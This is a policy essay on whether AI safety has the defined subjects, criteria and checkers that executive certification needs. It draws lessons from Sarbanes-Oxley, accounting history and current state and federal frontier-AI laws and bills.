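# Whether AI safety has the standards that executive certification needs

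## What an executive certification is and what makes it meaningful

An executive certification is a statement, signed by a named senior officer, that something about the company is true. The officer is personally liable if it is false. The best-known example is in the US, where the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has since 2002 required chief executives and chief financial officers to certify the reports their companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the securities regulator. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison.

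Suppose a legislature wanted a similar certification from the companies that build the most powerful AI systems, and the head of one of them signed a statement that "our model is safe". What would make that statement true or false? For a set of accounts, there is a fairly good answer, though most of it depends on things other than the signature itself.

### What officers sign under Sarbanes-Oxley

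The Act contains two certificates. Section 302, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, covers every annual and quarterly report. The principal executive officer and the principal financial officer each certify that:

1. they have reviewed the report;
2. to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact (one that could sway a reader's decision) and leaves out no material fact whose absence would make it misleading;
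3. to their knowledge, the financial statements fairly present the company's condition and results in all material respects;
4. they are responsible for the company's internal controls (procedures that prevent or detect a specified failure and leave evidence that they ran), have designed them so that material information reaches the officers, have evaluated them within the 90 days before the report, and have put their conclusions in it;
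5. they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee of every significant deficiency in those controls, of any material weakness (a flaw serious enough that a significant misstatement could reasonably go uncaught), and of any fraud, material or not, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls;
6. they have stated in the report whether the controls changed significantly after the evaluation, and what they did to correct weaknesses.

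Clauses 2 and 3 cover only what the officer knows, so on their own they would reward an officer for not finding out about problems. Clause 4 removes much of that reward by requiring the officer to certify that they also built the channels for reporting bad news. Under clause 5, the officer gives the auditors a list of the weak points. Anyone drafting a certificate for another field should probably copy clauses 4 and 5 before the more famous clause about fair presentation.

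The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), the rule that put section 302 into effect, changed the fourth clause in a way that matters outside accounting. In place of "internal controls" it has a new term, "disclosure controls and procedures": whatever a company does to make sure that it records, processes and reports on time everything the law requires it to disclose. That takes in more than bookkeeping. News of a major lawsuit has to find its way to the officers too. (Section 404 of the Act separately requires a yearly management report on financial controls, under the SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003).)

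Section 906 is shorter and carries the criminal penalties. It sits in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. With each periodic report that contains financial statements, the same two officers certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting provisions of securities law, and that its information fairly presents the company's financial condition and results in all material respects. The certificate has no "to my knowledge" in it. Knowledge comes in with the offence:

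- An officer who certifies knowing that the report does not meet these requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both.
- An officer who does so willfully, with the same knowledge, faces up to $5 million, up to 20 years, or both.

Section 906 does not define "willfully". Both tiers require the officer to know that the report does not meet stated requirements, so an honest mistake, however large, is not a crime under the section.

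Under section 304, if misconduct leads to a restatement of the accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer must repay the bonuses and share-sale profits they received in the 12 months after the faulty document came out. The U.S. Code does not make repayment depend on what either officer knew.

### Certification, audit and approval

A notice in the Federal Register (2017) describes an outside auditor's opinion as an independent view of whether the financial statements are fair in all material respects, which narrows the gap between what managers know and what investors know. Auditors aim for "reasonable assurance", which the Center for Audit Quality (2022), a group that represents American audit firms, describes as high but not absolute. They aim for the same level in an "examination" of something other than accounts, and for a lower level, "limited assurance", in a "review".

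An outside auditor's opinion does not replace an executive's certification. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US public companies. Its standard *Attest Engagements*, which originated with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), requires the company to accept responsibility for its claim and not to base the claim solely on the auditor's work. It also bars the auditor from taking on the company's role. By the same principle, a chief executive should not certify a model's safety just because an outside evaluator found nothing wrong.

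A regulator's approval is a decision by a public authority that something may go ahead. When the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug, the agency has judged for itself that the benefits justify the risks, and the company may then sell it. The SEC does not approve annual reports in this way. The company publishes the report on its own assurance that it is true, and faces penalties later if it was false. Certification therefore suits a state that lacks the officials to judge every case in advance, though the state still needs someone who can judge afterwards.

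### What a certificate needs before it means anything

To be worth signing or reading, an executive certification needs a defined subject, a suitable standard for judging that subject, evidence the signer can obtain, and someone who could show if it was false.

Accounts have a defined subject almost for free: this company, this quarter. In other fields the drafter has to supply it. The IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other Than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, an international standard usually known as ISAE 3000, makes it a precondition of any engagement that the subject be identifiable and open to consistent measurement. (The IAASB is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board.)

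Under ISAE 3000, whoever makes a claim needs a reasonable basis for it, and an auditor's later review is no substitute. Establishing that basis may take a formal process with extensive internal controls, but the evidence will ordinarily be "persuasive rather than conclusive". Nobody is certain about a large company's accounts, so a lack of certainty about an AI model does not by itself rule out certifying something about it.

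A certification also needs someone who could prove the officer wrong, because a heavy penalty for lying deters little if no outsider can notice the lie. In finance this may be an auditor with access to the ledgers, an employee who knows about the side letter, or an SEC investigator with a subpoena. Section 303 of the Act protects auditors by forbidding officers to coerce, manipulate or fraudulently mislead them. AI has far fewer people who can check an officer's claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and public products. When a company does grant deeper access, it usually does so by private contract and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result. The paper grades possible audits on four levels of assurance. Auditors could rule out significant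 deception by the company only at the highest level, and in January 2026 the paper judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

### The test of suitable criteria

The yardstick needs the longest treatment, because the assurance profession has a worked-out test for it and because AI has the most trouble here. Accountants call the yardstick "criteria". Under PCAOB standards, criteria are suitable only if they have four attributes:

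- Objectivity: they are free from bias.
- Measurability: they permit reasonably consistent measurements, in numbers or in words.
- Completeness: they leave out no factor that would alter the conclusion.
- Relevance: they bear on the subject.

ISAE 3000 lists five characteristics of suitable criteria. Its neutrality and reliability roughly correspond to the AICPA's objectivity and measurability, and it adds understandability. The AICPA is revising its attestation standards in 2026. AICPA & CIMA attribute the changes to growing demand for assurance on matters such as sustainability, digital assets and cybersecurity. Nothing in that explanation suggests that the basic requirements for criteria will soon loosen.

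The strictest requirement is measurability, which means that competent people using the same criteria should ordinarily get materially similar results. They need not always agree, because the work involves professional judgment, but an auditor should not accept the job if the criteria are too subjective or vague to produce reasonably consistent results. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) suggests testing a legal rule by asking whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as properly prepared under it. If they could, the rule is probably too vague to serve as criteria by itself.

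Criteria ordinarily count as suitable if expert groups write them through due process, with a public comment period. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA standard names some that qualify, including the internal-control criteria of COSO, a group of American accounting and finance associations. A company may write its own criteria, but the auditor must then test them against the four attributes.

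One statement an executive might certify is that "revenue was recognized under accounting standards". Suppose a software company sells a three-year subscription on December 1 for $3 million, paid in advance, and books the whole sum as revenue for the year ending December 31. Accounting standards tie revenue to the service delivered. By year-end the company has delivered one month of 36, so it should have booked about $83,000. These rules came from a standard-setter rather than the company, which makes them objective. Two accountants reading the contract would reach the same figure or close to it. The standards also cover complications such as refunds and bundled services, and investors care about the answer. Harder contracts require more judgment, and accountants do disagree about them, but they disagree about how a written rule applies to a document that both sides can read. If the chief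 financial officer knew all this and signed anyway, a prosecutor could explain in a page why the certification was false.

### The AI terms

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Laws usually define frontier developers by the computing power used to train their models and by their revenue.

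A safety framework is a set of rules that a developer writes and publishes for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its models. It typically names dangerous abilities that a model could have and the safeguards the developer will apply if a model comes close to having them. The developer can revise the framework.

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's tests, limits and safeguards. It is the closest thing in AI to an annual report, but AI has no equivalent of accounting standards to govern how developers write one.

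Much of a system card's safety content comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack or helping someone make a biological weapon. The results depend on elicitation, which is testers' efforts to bring out the most the model can do. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not try hard enough.

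### Testing "the model poses acceptable risk"

This statement is relevant because it covers exactly what a government or a worried citizen would like to know. That is why it is tempting to make someone sign it.

In an executive certification, "the model" could mean the trained network alone or the product with its filters and monitoring. It could also mean the version on sale or the one staff use internally. Brundage and colleagues stress that harm can come from a model no customer uses, and that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. A drafter can mostly remove this ambiguity by naming a version, a configuration and a date.

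It is harder to judge whether a certification is complete. Brundage and colleagues sort the risks into deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the system, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction. An officer who had looked only at misuse might in good conscience sign for a model that a foreign intelligence service could steal, and the word "risk" is too vague to determine whether that officer left something out.

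The statement that a model's risk is acceptable is not measurable, because no standard defines "acceptable". Two competent evaluators could reach opposite conclusions from the same results, such as evidence that a model helps a novice through some of the steps of growing a pathogen. One might call the risk acceptable because the remaining steps are the difficult ones, while the other might call it unacceptable because millions of people will have the model. By ICAEW's check, both conclusions would count as properly prepared. The statement also lacks objectivity because, without an outside standard, the company sets the threshold, and it wants to release the model.

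The PCAOB standard lists prospective information among the things auditors may examine, so the statement being about the future does not by itself explain these problems. The standard allows for forecasts having a wider range of reasonable estimates than hard data, but a forecast of next year's sales still has a unit and a date when the actual figure will be known. If the criteria are too vague for an examination, the standard also rules out a review, which gives less assurance.

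A vague statement can still be a lie. If an executive has read an internal memo concluding that the model could help kill thousands of people, and thinks the memo is right, they do not believe that the risk is acceptable and would be lying if they certified that it was. By signing, executives would therefore vouch for their own sincerity. But this would expose only officers who left evidence of their disbelief, and not sincere optimists, who may be more dangerous. Under Section 906, by contrast, the officer's knowledge concerns whether a report meets requirements that don't depend on anyone's opinion, and "acceptable risk" has no such requirements.

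The assurance standards offer ways to make part of a statement like this auditable. Under ISAE 3000, if suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a subject, an auditor can report on that aspect alone, and may need to make clear that the report does not cover the rest. Where a law is too vague, ICAEW would have management write a "basis of preparation", which explains how it has applied the law to its own case and why. The auditor then uses this document together with the law. An AI company could likewise define "acceptable" by specifying the harms, tests and scores it uses. Outsiders could then check the claim, but only against criteria the company had set for itself. The IAASB standard treats purpose-built criteria as unsuitable if the result would mislead the people meant to rely on it, and a certificate headed "acceptable risk" could easily mislead a reader who had not read the company's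 definition.

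## What finance had in place before executives had to sign

An AI company that writes its own definition of "acceptable" is in roughly the same position as an American company before 1933. No general federal law required companies to publish accounts at that time, and those that published them largely chose their own accounting methods. By July 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, finance had accounting standards, auditing standards and a framework for judging internal controls. The controls framework came last and was by far the hardest to establish.

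### Accounts that outsiders could check

The Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling securities to the public to file accounts that an independent accountant had certified. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and required listed companies to keep filing reports. Investors now had a public record and could sue over falsehoods in it, but neither act contained rules for measuring profit.

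The SEC began to fill that gap in 1937 with a series of published opinions, collected in its *Accounting Series Releases* (1968). In the release that did most for standards, issued in April 1938, the SEC announced that it would presume a company's accounts misleading if they rested on principles without "substantial authoritative support", even if a footnote disclosed the method. The SEC mostly left it to accountants to supply that support. A committee of their professional body issued bulletins from 1939, and the Accounting Principles Board took over in 1959. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body independent of the profession, replaced that board in 1973.

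Practice lagged well behind. In May 1938, five years after the first act, the SEC's chief accountant was still circulating a list of common faults that included audit certificates with no date or no handwritten signature.

A fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins then exposed gaps in what auditors checked. The American Institute of Accountants (1939), the profession's national body, described the fraud in a confidential letter to its members. At the end of 1937 the company reported about $70 million of inventory and customer debts, of which about $19 million did not exist. The president, the assistant treasurer and the head of the stock department were allegedly three brothers using assumed names, with a fourth brother helping from outside the company. They invented suppliers, customers and a Canadian finance house, and forged the paperwork to match.

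The auditors had spent 21,000 hours on that year's accounts. They had compared invoices with ledgers and received confirmations of the inventory by mail from the supposed suppliers. They also held certificates of the inventory's quantity and condition, signed by two or more responsible company officials, and the balance sheet disclosed this. The certificates were a kind of executive certification, 65 years before Sarbanes-Oxley, but about $10 million of the inventory they covered did not exist. At the president's request, the auditors had not written to customers to confirm what they owed.

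By October 1939 the profession had its first formal auditing statement, which opens the American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948). It said auditors should attend the counting of inventory and confirm debts directly with the debtors, where practicable and reasonable. The statement came with a warning about the extra expense and an assurance that existing methods had, with very few exceptions, proved sufficient. Still, an auditor who watched the count no longer relied entirely on paper that the company's own officers could have forged.

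### The long argument over controls

Auditors had also stopped checking every transaction. They tested samples, so they needed to know whether a company's own procedures would catch errors in the rest. In 1941 the SEC wrote that practice into its rules. The SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure* (2003) describes this history. For decades, internal control was mainly a matter between a company and its auditor.

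That changed with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. The Watergate special prosecutor's office had uncovered illegal political donations by companies, and the SEC went on to find that secret corporate payments were widespread at home and abroad. Congress responded by requiring public companies to keep internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that:

- staff carry out transactions only as management has authorized;
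- the company records transactions well enough to prepare proper accounts and keep track of its assets;
- only people with management's authorization have access to those assets;
- the company compares its records with the actual assets at reasonable intervals and acts on any differences.

Congress took these provisions from an auditing standard. They made it a legal question whether a company had particular controls, but gave managers no agreed way to judge whether the whole system of controls was effective.

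In April 1979 the SEC proposed that managers report publicly on their controls and that an outside accountant examine the report. Critics objected to the cost and said the report would amount to declaring whether the company was obeying the 1977 act. In *Opening Statement of the Honorable Harold M. Williams*, the SEC's chairman (Williams, 1980) backed his staff's recommendation to withdraw the proposal, rely on voluntary reporting and reconsider in three years. He still urged companies to document their controls, because a system's adequacy usually becomes a legal issue only after the system has failed, and the company then needs records to show that the failure was an isolated lapse.

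After another run of corporate failures, five accounting organizations set up the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting in 1985. It became known as the Treadway Commission, after its chairman, James Treadway. *The Treadway Commission Report*, a later review of the commission's work, lists Drysdale Government Securities and Baldwin-United among the failures. In its 1987 report, the commission recommended that all public companies publish a management report and that its sponsors agree on a common reference point for internal control.

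The SEC tried to act on the first recommendation before anyone had carried out the second. Its 1988 proposal would have had the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the controller sign a report assessing whether the company's controls were effective. *SEC Proposed Rules on Report of Management Responsibilities* (Akers, 1991) reviews the 115 responses to the proposal. About 40% of respondents already published some report on controls. But of those who commented on assessing effectiveness, about 80% opposed requiring it, mainly because the proposal contained no definite criteria. They predicted that managers would write boilerplate, or that readers would be misled because they would not know what "effective" meant. Most also thought the signatures were unnecessary because the same officers already signed the annual report.

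Companies had an interest in saying this, but they were right about the criteria. An AI company could send in much the same letter today about a certificate of acceptable risk.

After the savings-and-loan crisis, Congress passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act in December 1991. The act required the chief executive and the chief financial or accounting officer of larger banks to sign a yearly report assessing the bank's controls over financial reporting, and an outside accountant to attest to that assessment. Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley later reused the arrangement and some of the wording.

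The common reference point arrived in 1992. The Treadway sponsors, as the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations (COSO), published *Internal Control—Integrated Framework*, which treats internal control as a process that gives reasonable assurance of effective operations, reliable financial reporting and compliance with the law. It has five components:

- **Control environment:** the conduct that directors and managers expect, reward and punish.
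- **Risk assessment:** working out what could stop the company from meeting its objectives.
- **Control activities:** specific checks, such as a second person's approval for a large payment.
- **Information and communication:** getting the relevant facts to the people who need them.
- **Monitoring:** finding out whether the rest still works.

This gave managers and auditors a common list of things to look for, but it left some questions of scope open. COSO gave the example of a warehouse fence, which is normally an operational control because a physical count will reveal any theft before it distorts the accounts. If the company relies on running inventory records without a count, the fence is also a control over financial reporting.

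### How big an error matters

Both the accounts and the controls depend on materiality. The US Supreme Court held in 1976 that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information. Accountants often use a simpler test and presume that an error of less than 5% is immaterial.

The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) gives an example in which errors overstate a company's net income by 4% and its earnings per share by two cents. Suppose such a company has 200 million shares and truly earned $100 million, or $0.50 a share, but reports $104 million, or $0.52 a share. The $4 million error looks immaterial under the simple test because it is less than 5% of the true profit, which is $5 million.

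Now suppose that stock analysts expected $0.51. The reported figure beats their forecast by a cent, but the true figure misses it by a cent. According to the SEC's staff, a small error can be material if, among other reasons, it hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations, turns a loss into a profit, keeps the company within the terms of a loan, or raises managers' bonuses. The chief financial officer should probably treat the $4 million error as material in this case and correct it.

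The staff accept 5% as a first step but warn that relying on it exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". They are especially critical of deliberate small errors, since a manager who chooses to misstate earnings by 4% presumably thinks investors will care.

Managers also stretch the concept in the other direction. Acito, Burks and Johnson, in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, studied companies' correspondence with the SEC about accounting errors. In most cases, managers called an error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a lot and in several periods. These companies may not be typical, because their filings had already drawn questions.

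A certificate can therefore rest on a term that needs judgment. Arguments about materiality in accounts are easier to settle because people share a unit, dollars, and have a particular reader in mind, the investor. If a developer had to certify that it had left nothing "material" out of a system card, whoever drafted the certificate would need to specify an equivalent unit and reader.

### What Enron had, and lacked

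The energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. It had accounting standards to follow and a legal duty to keep adequate controls. It also had an audit committee and a leading audit firm, Arthur Andersen, and its chief executive had signed its annual report.

One of the standards concerned "special-purpose entities", separate businesses that companies set up for a particular deal. A company could keep such an entity's debts off its own balance sheet if, among other conditions, outsiders had put in equity worth at least 3% of the entity's assets. Enron structured deals to meet that minimum and used partnerships run by its own chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. At least one entity, Chewco, had less than 3% outside equity. In November 2001 Enron restated its accounts, cutting four years of reported earnings by nearly $600 million.

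Andersen had a chance to object in 1997, when it proposed $51 million in corrections to Enron's accounts. Enron declined to make them, and Andersen accepted this on the grounds that the amounts were immaterial, although Enron's reported profit that year was $105 million. By 2000 Andersen was earning about $25 million a year from auditing Enron and about $27 million from other work for it.

Enron followed the letter of some rules while defeating their purpose and broke others outright, and the people paid to catch this had strong reasons not to press the issue. Better-written standards would have helped with the 3% rule but would have done little about Andersen's fees or a chief executive who could plead ignorance. Jeffrey Skilling, who was chief executive for part of 2001, told Congress in February 2002 that he was not an accountant. Sarbanes-Oxley restricted auditors' other work for audit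 clients, created the PCAOB to inspect auditors, and required chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports, which made it harder for them to plead ignorance.

The SEC had already tried out its own certificate. On June 27, 2002, two days after the telecoms company WorldCom disclosed a huge accounting fraud, the SEC issued its *Order Requiring the Filing of Sworn Statements*. The order required the chief executives and chief financial officers of companies with more than $1.2 billion in annual revenue to swear that recent reports were materially accurate and complete, or explain under oath why they could not. The SEC's first list included 945 companies (SEC, 2002), and a list it posted a month later included 947 (SEC, 2002).

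About a week before the main deadline, the Los Angeles Times' *Few Firms Rushing to Certify Results* reported that officers of only 87 out of 704 companies had filed. According to the SEC (2002), reports from 691 companies were due on August 14, and officers of 16 of those companies filed explanations or other statements instead of certifying. The SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, declared the exercise a success. The low number of refusals could mean that nearly all the accounts were sound, or that nearly everyone was willing to swear to them regardless. Either way, officers of some of the largest companies in the world gave a definite answer under oath within seven weeks, and they could hardly have done so without existing accounts, rules and audits.

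### Who pays the standard-setters

A standard-setter that depends on the companies it writes rules for has a problem similar to Andersen's. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, describes how international accounting dealt with this problem. Professional accounting bodies founded the International Accounting Standards Committee in 1973 and ran it as a club for a quarter-century. The SEC then refused to recognize its rules unless the club changed.

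In 2001 a new board replaced the committee. Its members worked full-time and had to cut ties with their firms, and a separate foundation paid them. Since 2009, public authorities such as the SEC and the European Commission have sat on a monitoring board that can veto appointments but has no say over the standards themselves. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards. The United States does not, but its own board, the FASB, has a similar design. The FASB used to rely on voluntary contributions, which Sarbanes-Oxley replaced with a compulsory fee on public companies.

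Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, wants a similar body for frontier AI because the companies already have safety procedures but auditors have no independent standard to check them against. His claim that accounting solved this problem fifty years ago is too generous. By his own dates, the international board took 28 years to become independent of the industry that funded it, and it did so because a powerful regulator was withholding something it wanted. A standard-setter also cannot discipline a weak auditor, so Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" for AI. This non-profit, modeled on the PCAOB, could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval.

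### Section 404 and its repair

Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley finally required what the SEC had proposed in 1979. Each annual report must contain management's assessment of the company's internal control over financial reporting, and the outside auditor must attest to that assessment. Congress did not specify criteria for the assessment, and neither did the SEC's first draft of the rule. Everyone who answered the SEC's question about criteria asked it to include some.

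The 2003 rule requires management to use "a suitable, recognized control framework" from a body that followed due process, including wide distribution for public comment. To define "suitable", the SEC borrowed the four tests that the audit profession applies to criteria, and COSO's framework met them. The SEC did not make that framework compulsory, and named a Canadian and a British framework as suitable too. A law drafted this way can stay in force when any one standard is replaced, but it works only if at least one suitable standard exists.

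The rule requires management to state whether the controls are effective, not merely that it has seen nothing to suggest they are ineffective. Management needs documents to support its conclusion, and asking staff whether the controls work is generally not enough. If it finds even one material weakness, it cannot call the controls effective. Some commenters wanted the rule to cover wider business risks, but the SEC refused, partly because of the cost and partly because auditors had no tradition of testing controls over those risks.

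The definition of a material weakness then had to change. Under the PCAOB's Auditing Standard No. 2, of 2004, it was a deficiency that left "more than a remote likelihood" of a material misstatement going uncaught. Auditors who applied this test strictly had to investigate many improbable failures, and companies complained about the cost. Auditing Standard No. 5 replaced it in 2007. A material weakness is now a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that creates a "reasonable possibility" that controls will not prevent a material misstatement or detect it in time. The new standard also told auditors to start with the accounts where a serious error was most likely and to stop giving a separate opinion on management's own assessment. The SEC's *Amendments to Rules Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) changed the SEC's rules to match.

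Suppose one employee at the company that earns $100 million a year can both add new suppliers to its system and pay them. If those payments total $300,000 a year, an undetected fraud would probably be too small to matter. If they total $80 million and nobody reviews them, the company very likely has a material weakness, even if the employee has never stolen anything, because the finding depends on what the controls would let through. An auditor can therefore show that management is wrong about its controls before any harm has occurred.

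The SEC did not propose guidance for the managers doing the assessments until December 2006, more than four years after the law. Smaller companies had particular trouble, and the SEC (2005) gave them more time while a COSO task force, set up at the request of the SEC's staff, worked on their problems. COSO revised the whole framework in 2013, and FM magazine's *Newly released COSO framework a fresh look at internal control* reported that the revision spelled out 17 principles under the five components.

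The cost is still in dispute. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt many more companies from the auditor's attestation, partly by raising the main size threshold from $700 million to $2 billion (King & Spalding, *SEC Proposes Reforms to Registered Offering Framework and Public Company Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Managers would still have to make their own assessment. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected that about 81% of the domestic companies in the SEC's analysis would then need no attestation.

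### Whether standards or signatures came first

Standards seem to have come first and made signing possible, at least for the accounts themselves. Accounting and auditing rules had been developing for more than sixty years before officers had to swear to anything in 2002, and the oath took seven weeks to organize. The failure of the 1988 proposal also suggests this order. Companies said they could not assess their controls without criteria, and the SEC did not impose a general duty to assess them until criteria existed.

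A fair amount of evidence also supports the rival reading, that standards for controls matured only because somebody would have to sign. According to the SEC's *Reports by Accountants on Internal Accounting Control* (1979), the auditors' standards board approved a draft standard for opinions on controls in December 1979, months after the SEC first proposed to require such opinions. COSO grew out of the commission that recommended management reports. Congress required signed reports from bankers the year before COSO published its framework. Use of the framework was mostly voluntary for ten years after 1992, whereas the workable definition of material weakness, the guidance for managers and the help for small companies all came within five years of section 404.

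I would not lean too hard on the order of events, because scandals drove both sides of it.

Watergate led to the controls duty of 1977, the failures of the 1980s led to COSO, and Enron and WorldCom led to section 404. Some of the later "maturing" was also just the repair of an expensive first attempt. Even so, the second reading fits controls better than the first. The threat of a mandate did help to produce criteria in the 1980s, but the general mandate itself took hold only once there was a framework to use.

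AI safety today looks more like internal control in 1988 than like accounting in 2002. Many companies report something voluntarily, but without shared criteria, and a compulsory statement could easily turn into boilerplate. The history gives some support to making officers sign for their controls once a rough framework has been through public comment, with the expectation that the first few years will be expensive and the framework will improve with use. It gives much less support to making them sign that a risk is acceptable in the hope that a standard will follow. Even section 404, which followed 25 years of argument, covers only whether a company's controls would catch a material error in its accounts.

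## What AI laws and pledges already require, and who signs

No federal or state law now in force in the United States requires an AI executive to personally certify that a model is safe, or even that the company followed its own safety framework. Existing laws place their duties on the company. A federal bill calls for signatures from named outside auditors and assessors, not executives. Six leading AI companies have made pledges to the White House in language that resembles section 404, but there is no penalty for breaking them.

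### State laws bind the company

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. For each new model, it must publish a report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk and explaining how far outsiders took part in them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

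SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

Suppose a developer announces that it ran every test in its framework before releasing a model, but one team had run out of time and skipped a test. The staff who wrote the announcement believed it was true but never asked. A court might well find it unreasonable to publish such a claim without checking, and the exception would then not apply. The company therefore has a reason to check, but its chief executive has much less of one, because the penalty is a civil fine on the company of up to $1 million per violation. For a company at the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

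SB 53 does not require an outside audit, so in practice an insider would probably have to expose a false statement. The act protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state attorney general can sue.

New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

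Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. California's SB 813, from September 2026, concerns independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers. AB 1405, from the same month, concerns a state registry of AI auditors, due by 2029. Audits and registries would make a false statement easier to catch, but they do not require an executive to sign it.

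### The certificate in SB 1047

California came close to requiring an executive's signature in 2024. Early drafts of SB 1047, a broader safety bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, would have required each developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify every year under penalty of perjury that the developer was complying with the bill.

Opponents exaggerated when they warned founders that they could go to prison for failing to foresee how others would misuse a model, since perjury requires a statement that the signer knows to be false. Even so, Wiener replaced the criminal penalties with civil ones in August 2024. In the final text, the officer still had to sign a yearly statement of compliance to the attorney general. The statement had to describe how the officer had verified compliance and what materials they had reviewed.

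That last requirement is worth copying, because an officer who has to list what they read before signing will find it hard to claim ignorance later, and an investigator will know where to start. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. Wiener's bill the next year, SB 53, dropped the requirement for an officer's signature.

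### Who would sign under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American scheme for making and checking statements about frontier AI is still a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and place two kinds of outside checker between developers and the government. It would not require a developer's chief executive or any other officer to sign anything about safety.

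The first checker is a compliance auditor. Any developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million over the past three years would have to hire one every year. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with its own framework, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs to certify the results. The developer may not tie the auditor's pay to those results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

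As part of the controls review, the auditor must examine whether the developer has designated and empowered senior people to carry out the framework. This presupposes that someone senior is responsible, so a drafter could add an executive certification here in a sentence or two. The current bill requires a developer to register three points of contact, but the only duty it gives any of them is "receiving inquiries".

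The second checker is a licensed IVO. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain one for continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months. The IVO's lead partner signs each report and certifies that:

- the report is accurate and omits no material information;
- the IVO was qualified to do the assessment;
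- the IVO is free from conflicts of interest, as the regulations define them;
- the assessment complied with the regulations.

A partner could honestly certify all four points for a report that described a model as dangerous, because the points cover the quality of the work, not the model. The bill also requires a second signature, on something much harder to judge. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix the problems identified in the report. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those fixes are adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

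The bill defines that phrase as mitigation good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is as hard to measure as "acceptable risk", because the bill gives no common unit for comparing a benefit such as faster drug discovery with a risk such as a small chance of an engineered epidemic. Each license applicant would also propose its own benchmarks and methods, subject to minimum requirements that the Under Secretary must write within 180 days. People in finance took much longer than that to agree on criteria for controls, which was an easier task.

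An IVO would lose its license if a model it verified turned out to lack acceptable mitigation, unless it had flagged the weakness and the developer ignored the advice. That should discourage IVOs from approving models too easily, but it could also encourage them to flag everything, much as auditors did under the first section 404 standard. Private lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill makes licensed IVOs immune from claims over catastrophic harm, except where their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

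### What a false statement would cost

The bill's penalties depend heavily on which document contains the falsehood.

| Document | Who makes the statement, and to whom | Who can check it | Penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 framework and model reports | The company, to the public | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act framework and incident reports | The company, to the public and the state | State officials | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
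| FRONTIER Act report on a new model | The company, to the public | Compliance auditor; attorneys general | Up to $1 million per violation per day, if the company knew |
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | The lead auditor, to the developer, which publishes a redacted copy | Under Secretary | None stated for the auditor |
| FRONTIER Act IVO report | The lead partner, to the Under Secretary and the developer | Under Secretary, who can order a repeat | Loss of license |
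| FRONTIER Act post-assessment report | The company, to the Under Secretary | The IVO | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

The ban on knowingly false statements covers only the report that accompanies a new or substantially changed model. It has a good-faith exception like California's. But because the ban requires knowledge, the sincere staff who failed to ask about the skipped test would probably not have broken it. Their company might still be liable for the separate violation of failing to follow its framework.

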